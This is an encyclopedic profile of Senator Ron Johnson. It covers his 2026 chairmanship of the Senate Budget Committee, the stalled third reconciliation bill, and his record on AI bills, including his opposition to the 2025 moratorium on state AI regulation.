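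The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the enacted law would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion over ten years, before interest on the extra borrowing. In a statement quoted by Redman (2026) in *Ron Johnson Will Become Senate Budget Committee Chair*, Tammy Baldwin, Wisconsin's Democratic senator, used the same figure against Johnson and accused him of helping to approve the largest cut to Medicaid and food assistance in history. Others objected that Johnson had reversed his position. Garcia (2025), in *How a handful of Republicans learned to stop worrying*, placed him among the Republicans who had attacked the bill and then seemed at ease with voting for it.

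Johnson's reply is a reasonable defence of his tax policy. Without the law, many households would have paid more in 2026, and he has never supported reducing the deficit by raising taxes. But his reply does not answer the charge that he abandoned his own test. His June analysis compared the bill with a projection in which the tax cuts expired, and on that basis he warned that it would make deficits worse. He emphasised the tax increase the bill avoided only after voting for it.

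### Chairman of the Budget Committee

Republican senators named Johnson chairman of the Budget Committee on July 21, 2026, after the previous chairman, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, died that month following a brief illness. Johnson was the committee's fourth most senior Republican, but Redman explains that two of the senators ahead of him, Chuck Grassley and Mike Crapo, already chaired other committees, and the third, John Cornyn of Texas, was leaving the Senate after losing his primary. In a statement published as Urban Milwaukee's *Sen. Johnson Named Chairman of the U.S. Senate Committee on the Budget* (2026), Johnson said he would serve "for the remainder of the year". He planned to define the country's fiscal problem, expose fraud in government programmes and help enact as much of Trump's agenda as possible.

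Since January 2025, Johnson had chaired a smaller panel, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which is part of the Homeland Security Committee and can issue subpoenas. He used it largely to pursue his claims about COVID-19 vaccines. At a hearing in May 2025, he accused health officials of playing down myocarditis, a heart inflammation that is a rare side effect of some of the vaccines. Regulators had added a warning about it in June 2021, so the dispute was mainly over whether officials had acted quickly and openly enough. In June 2026, he questioned a $1.24 billion federal vaccine award to Pfizer and asked a medical journal why it had removed an article on vaccines and sudden infant death syndrome, according to press releases carried by Urban Milwaukee.

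The Budget Committee's chairman has less power over money than the committee's name suggests. He drafts the Senate's budget resolution, but other committees write the reconciliation bill that follows, and the Appropriations Committee handles agencies' yearly funding. The chairman also influences how the Senate measures a bill's cost. In 2025 Graham used that authority to treat the expiring tax cuts as already permanent, so extending them appeared to cost nothing.

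### The third reconciliation bill

Republicans had passed two reconciliation bills since Trump's return to office, the 2025 law and one in the summer of 2026 that provided nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement. Trump wanted a third. He had asked for $350 billion through reconciliation as part of a $1.5 trillion defence budget, while the United States was at war with Iran. He also wanted the bill to include parts of the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and photo identification at the polls.

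Johnson supported both aims. In May 2026 he had told Wisconsin Republicans that the party should abolish the filibuster to pass the voting bill, arguing that Democrats would abolish it themselves once they had the chance. With the filibuster still in place, he worked with Representative Bryan Steil of Wisconsin to move the bill through reconciliation. The Byrd rule was an obstacle because a voting requirement is not in itself a tax or spending measure. House leaders hoped to get around this by offering grants to states that adopted stricter identification rules.

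The House, under Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana (no relation to the senator), acted first. On July 22 it adopted a budget resolution for a $95 billion package by 216 votes to 214, Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026) reported. The resolution required no spending cuts to offset the cost. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of two Republicans who voted against it, called the plan "a slush fund for the Iran War".

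Ron Johnson released the Senate version on August 7. The two plans differed mainly in the money for voter identification:

| Purpose | House resolution | Johnson's resolution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defence | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Intelligence | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Farm aid | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Voter identification | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $95 billion | $105 billion |

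The text of his resolution allowed up to $150 billion, again without offsets. He said the higher ceiling would give committees flexibility and that the final bill would cost less, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). Picon (2026) noted in *Senate releases ‘reconciliation 3.0’ outline with energy section* that the plan also allowed up to $1 billion of energy spending. Johnson blamed Democrats for the need to use reconciliation, saying that Congress would have passed such a request easily "in less partisan times".

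Johnson's first budget resolution as chairman proposed new spending and required no cuts. Shortly before he took over, Barry Burden, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had told Redman that Johnson would probably do as much as he could to cut spending. The sums were small next to a $7 trillion budget, and Johnson considered the military money necessary. But he had once opposed a veterans' bill because it lacked offsets, and he was now asking colleagues to accept a larger version of the House plan without them.

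The resolution's design also made it hard to pass. It gave instructions to 11 committees, compared with four in the House plan, to avoid disputes over which committee had authority under the Senate's rules. This let Democrats offer amendments on many more subjects and force vulnerable Republicans into awkward votes. Johnson left out the Finance Committee, however, which kept health and welfare programmes off the list. Hours after he published the text, Republican leaders concluded they lacked the votes and dropped a planned procedural vote. Johnson said Trump had agreed to let them work through August and September on a "better reconciliation bill".

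September passed without a deal. Shortly before the midterm elections, Senate Majority Leader John Thune still said he did not have the votes, according to Raw Story's *Desperate GOP bid to salvage MAGA agenda clashes with reality*. Democrats won both chambers in November, leaving Republicans in control only until January 3, 2027. In *After losing Congress, will Republicans finally manage to pass their agenda?*, Meyer and Dillard (2026) described some Republicans urging colleagues to work through weekends and holidays before then.

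On November 16 Johnson said he expected "a relatively simple package that makes it pretty easy" and hoped the Senate would pass a resolution that week (Political Wire, *Johnson Hopes for ‘Relatively Simple’ GOP Spending Bill*, 2026). Two days later, after a meeting of Republican senators, he said they "probably" would not move that week, though a bill was not "off the table". Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans thought a $350 billion defence package had no chance of passing without spending cuts. Jodey Arrington of Texas, the House Budget Committee chair, had told Johnson this directly.

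The Senate was reluctant to pass a bill with the cuts that the House demanded. Arrington said Republican senators feared that looking for savings in health care would open the way to amendments reversing the 2025 Medicaid cuts, and that some members of their own party might support those amendments. House conservatives were making much the same case against Johnson's project that he had made against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Republicans on the appropriations committees wanted to try bipartisan talks first, according to *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026), and the effort had stalled by the time lawmakers left for Thanksgiving.

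By December 3 the Senate had still not adopted Johnson's resolution, and Thune was pursuing a deal with Democrats. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and he took a first procedural step towards a year-end package combining temporary funding with the annual defence policy bill and other measures. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Republican senators were increasingly open to a Democratic proposal to replenish munitions while barring money for offensive operations against Iran. Such a package would need Democratic votes, so it would not depend on a budget resolution from Johnson's committee.

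His chairmanship is due to end when Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, less than six months after it began. His third term runs until January 2029, and his seat is next on the ballot in November 2028, when he will be 73. Burden thought Johnson was free to act as a "budget warrior" in 2026 because he had no re-election to worry about. But Johnson may still run in 2028, and he has already broken one pledge to leave the Senate.

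## How artificial intelligence entered his record

Artificial intelligence came into Johnson's work through the Homeland Security Committee, which took up several bills on the subject while he was chairman. When a committee approves a bill, the chairman normally reports it to the full Senate, so legislative databases list Johnson as the senator who reported these bills, although other senators wrote them. Since Johnson largely controlled the committee's agenda, he was at least willing to let the bills advance.

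### Bills on the government's own use of AI

The Deepfake Report Act would have required the secretary of homeland security to publish an annual report on the technology used to make realistic fake video, images and audio, according to the committee's report, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). LegiScan's *US SB2065* shows that Johnson reported the bill on September 10, 2019, and that the Senate passed it on October 24 by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected and none cast an individual vote. The last step LegiScan lists is the bill's referral to a House subcommittee.

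Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the AI in Government Act, which had cosponsors from both parties. It set up a centre to advise agencies on AI within the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. It also required the White House budget office to write guidance on using AI while protecting civil liberties, and agencies to publish their plans for following that guidance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $2 million a year. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill by voice vote, as part of a batch, on November 6, 2019, according to its report *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). Johnson attended, but a voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted. He submitted the report, which cited an estimate that automating routine tasks could save the government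 up to $41.1 billion a year. Committee staff usually draft such reports, so the citation is poor evidence of his own thinking, though the savings would appeal to a fiscal hawk.

Johnson took a recorded position on AI legislation in July 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Its chairman, Gary Peters of Michigan, had introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made federal agencies assess the risks of AI systems before using them in ways that affect people's rights or safety. The bill would also have banned agencies from using AI to read emotions from faces or to build social scoring systems. The committee approved it by 8 votes to 3. The committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment* (2024) shows that Johnson voted no by proxy "for the record only", so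 his vote did not count towards the total.

The report gives no reason for his vote. All seven Republicans on the committee opposed the bill, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who favours much stricter rules for AI companies than Johnson does. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who was not on the committee, had cosponsored it. The bill covered only the government's own use of AI, so opposing it did not commit Johnson to any view on rules for private companies or on state laws.

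### The AI moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered who should regulate AI, and Johnson had firm views on federal power. That May, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of what became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Guthrie said it was necessary to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, according to the technology news site The Markup (2025). His committee approved its part of the bill 30 to 24 along party lines, and the House passed the whole bill on May 22. The House version of the moratorium would have lasted ten years and did not replace the state laws with federal rules.

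A flat ban was vulnerable under the Byrd rule because stopping a state from enforcing a law does not in itself change federal spending or revenue. Senators soon raised that objection, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On June 5, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Chairman Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version that would provide $500 million in new funding through a federal programme that helps states extend broadband access. A state that wanted a share would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years.

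Attaching the moratorium to a grant gave it a budgetary effect. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that the moratorium could go ahead without 60 votes, as Brodkin reported in *Ted Cruz can’t get all Republicans to back his fight against* (2025).

The new design also weakened the moratorium, at least on paper, because a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. An equal split of the $500 million would give each of the fifty states $10 million, which a large state could easily refuse. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. If she was right, few states could have afforded to refuse. The parliamentarian was still reviewing that question in late June, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

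Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opposed the provision partly because of her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted general laws on subjects such as child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Congressional Record, 2025).

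EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that states might therefore still be unable to enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The objection is serious because a law against copying singers' voices has to burden companies whose software copies them, and the compromise did not explain how much burden was too much. The compromise also covered "automated decision systems", which could include a statistical model that produces a score and materially influences a human decision, so the moratorium could have applied to state rules on fairly ordinary software too.

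The deal collapsed on the night of June 30, during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators vote on one amendment after another to a reconciliation bill. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium. Shortly after four in the morning, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "terrific" and that it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested deleting the moratorium by voice vote, since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

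The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, in roll call vote 363. Johnson voted to remove it. Tillis cast the only no vote, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). The House accepted the bill without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

The lopsided result makes the moratorium look more unpopular than it was, because even Cruz voted to remove it after his compromise failed. Johnson's earlier opposition mattered more than his vote that morning. In June, The Texas Tribune had named him, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky among the provision's most ardent opponents. Those four Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have made 51 votes, just enough to delete it. If Blackburn had stuck with the compromise, the opponents would have needed another Republican.

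Blackburn and Cantwell led the public campaign against the moratorium and held a joint press conference on June 18 with their states' attorneys general. Opponents outside Congress included children's safety groups, Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. Johnson was one of a few Republican senators whose early opposition made a floor fight winnable.

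### Letting the states experiment

Johnson gave his reasons to The Hill on June 17, two weeks before the vote, for *AI moratorium sparks GOP battle over states' rights* (2025). He said he was "not a real fan of the federal government" and wanted to "let the states experiment." He did not think Congress should be "setting a federal standard right now" and prohibiting states from doing what they should in a federal republic.

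The argument for letting states experiment is strongest when nobody knows which rules will work. States can try different laws and learn from the results, and a bad law does less damage in one state than in fifty. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Texas nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, made a similar case to The Texas Tribune, describing states as laboratories whose laws could later become the foundation for federal ones. Johnson's comments to The Hill did not mention state laws becoming a basis for federal ones.

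Supporters of the moratorium thought that AI was a poor subject for state experiments. Cruz argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Companies usually offer the same AI system across the country, so a strict law in one large state can affect customers everywhere. California has passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, according to Stanford University figures cited by The Markup. A Wisconsin company might have to follow California's rules without having any say in them, and Johnson would presumably dislike that outside control.

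They also argued that conflicting rules would hurt small companies most, because large ones can better afford to comply with fifty sets of laws. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, said a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune that the United States was in a race with China and that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down".

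These are good arguments for a single national standard, but the moratorium did not create one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, objected that if the federal government does nothing and states can do nothing, Congress has in effect decided to put innovation ahead of everything else. Johnson's approach avoids that gap but keeps the patchwork of state laws. Nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force after the vote, and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In his comments to The Hill, Johnson did not address the problem this creates for a company that has to comply with them all.

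Johnson's allies Blackburn and Hawley want the federal government to regulate AI companies, but Johnson objected to the federal standard as well as to the ban on state laws. Blackburn wanted to protect particular state laws until Congress passed its own. She told the Senate that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on new technology, while states were already protecting children online and performers' voices and likenesses. Hawley worried about jobs and told The Hill, "I'm only for AI if it's good for the people".

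Broadband Breakfast reported that Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium in 2024, attributed its defeat largely to Republican hostility towards Big Tech. That explanation fits Blackburn and Hawley better than it fits Johnson, whose complaint in June was about the federal government.

### The defence bill and the search for a federal standard

In late 2025, House Republicans considered reviving the moratorium by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to this defence policy bill because Congress passes it every year. Trump had called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and the White House was pressing Congress to create one. The White House had also reportedly drafted an executive order to withhold some federal funds from states that regulated AI and to have the Justice Department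 sue them. Trump had not acted on the draft when House Republicans gave up on adding the moratorium to the defence bill, according to Fox News.

Fox News reported that House Republicans had pulled back from the moratorium, which left senators no provision to vote down. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* cited that story but said that Senate Republicans had blocked the moratorium. Resistance in the Senate probably still influenced House Republicans. The defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Majority Leader John Thune had acknowledged earlier that week that including a moratorium would be difficult. Johnson, Hawley and Blackburn all welcomed the House Republicans' decision.

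Hawley told Fox News that he agreed Congress should create one standard and that it could start by banning chatbots for minors. Blackburn's spokesperson said she would keep working on federal rules to protect children and rein in technology companies. Johnson was much less hopeful. He called AI an "enormously complex problem" and said the country would be better off if Congress "passed a lot fewer laws", citing health care as something it had botched. He said it was "hard to say" what to do about AI and complained that Congress does not follow a proper problem-solving process.

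He also distrusted the people advising Congress. "The real experts on this have got vested interests," he said, and he asked whether anyone could trust their advice. He had some reason for concern, since in May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders had told Cruz's committee that they opposed state-by-state regulation, which would impose costs on their companies. But many people who study AI do not work for those companies, and the companies can lobby state legislatures as well as Congress. His concern is a reason for lawmakers to examine industry advice carefully, but it does not clearly favor states over Congress.

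Johnson sometimes prefers national rules to state ones. In 2026 he supported national voter identification rules, which House leaders hoped to advance through grants to states, much as Cruz had used broadband money for the AI moratorium. The two positions don't contradict each other, because the Constitution explicitly gives Congress power over how states run federal elections. But Johnson's general dislike of federal power cannot explain why he would leave AI to the states but not voting. His doubts about whether Congress knows what to do with AI explain it better.

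By 2026 some members of Congress were trying to combine limits on state AI laws with federal rules. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September Congress was still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation.

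A bill like Obernolte and Trahan's would fill the gap that Beall said the 2025 moratorium left, but it would not meet Johnson's objection, since he had opposed both a federal standard and a ban on state rules. His words "right now" leave room for him to accept a national standard later, but he did not say in his 2025 comments what would change his mind.
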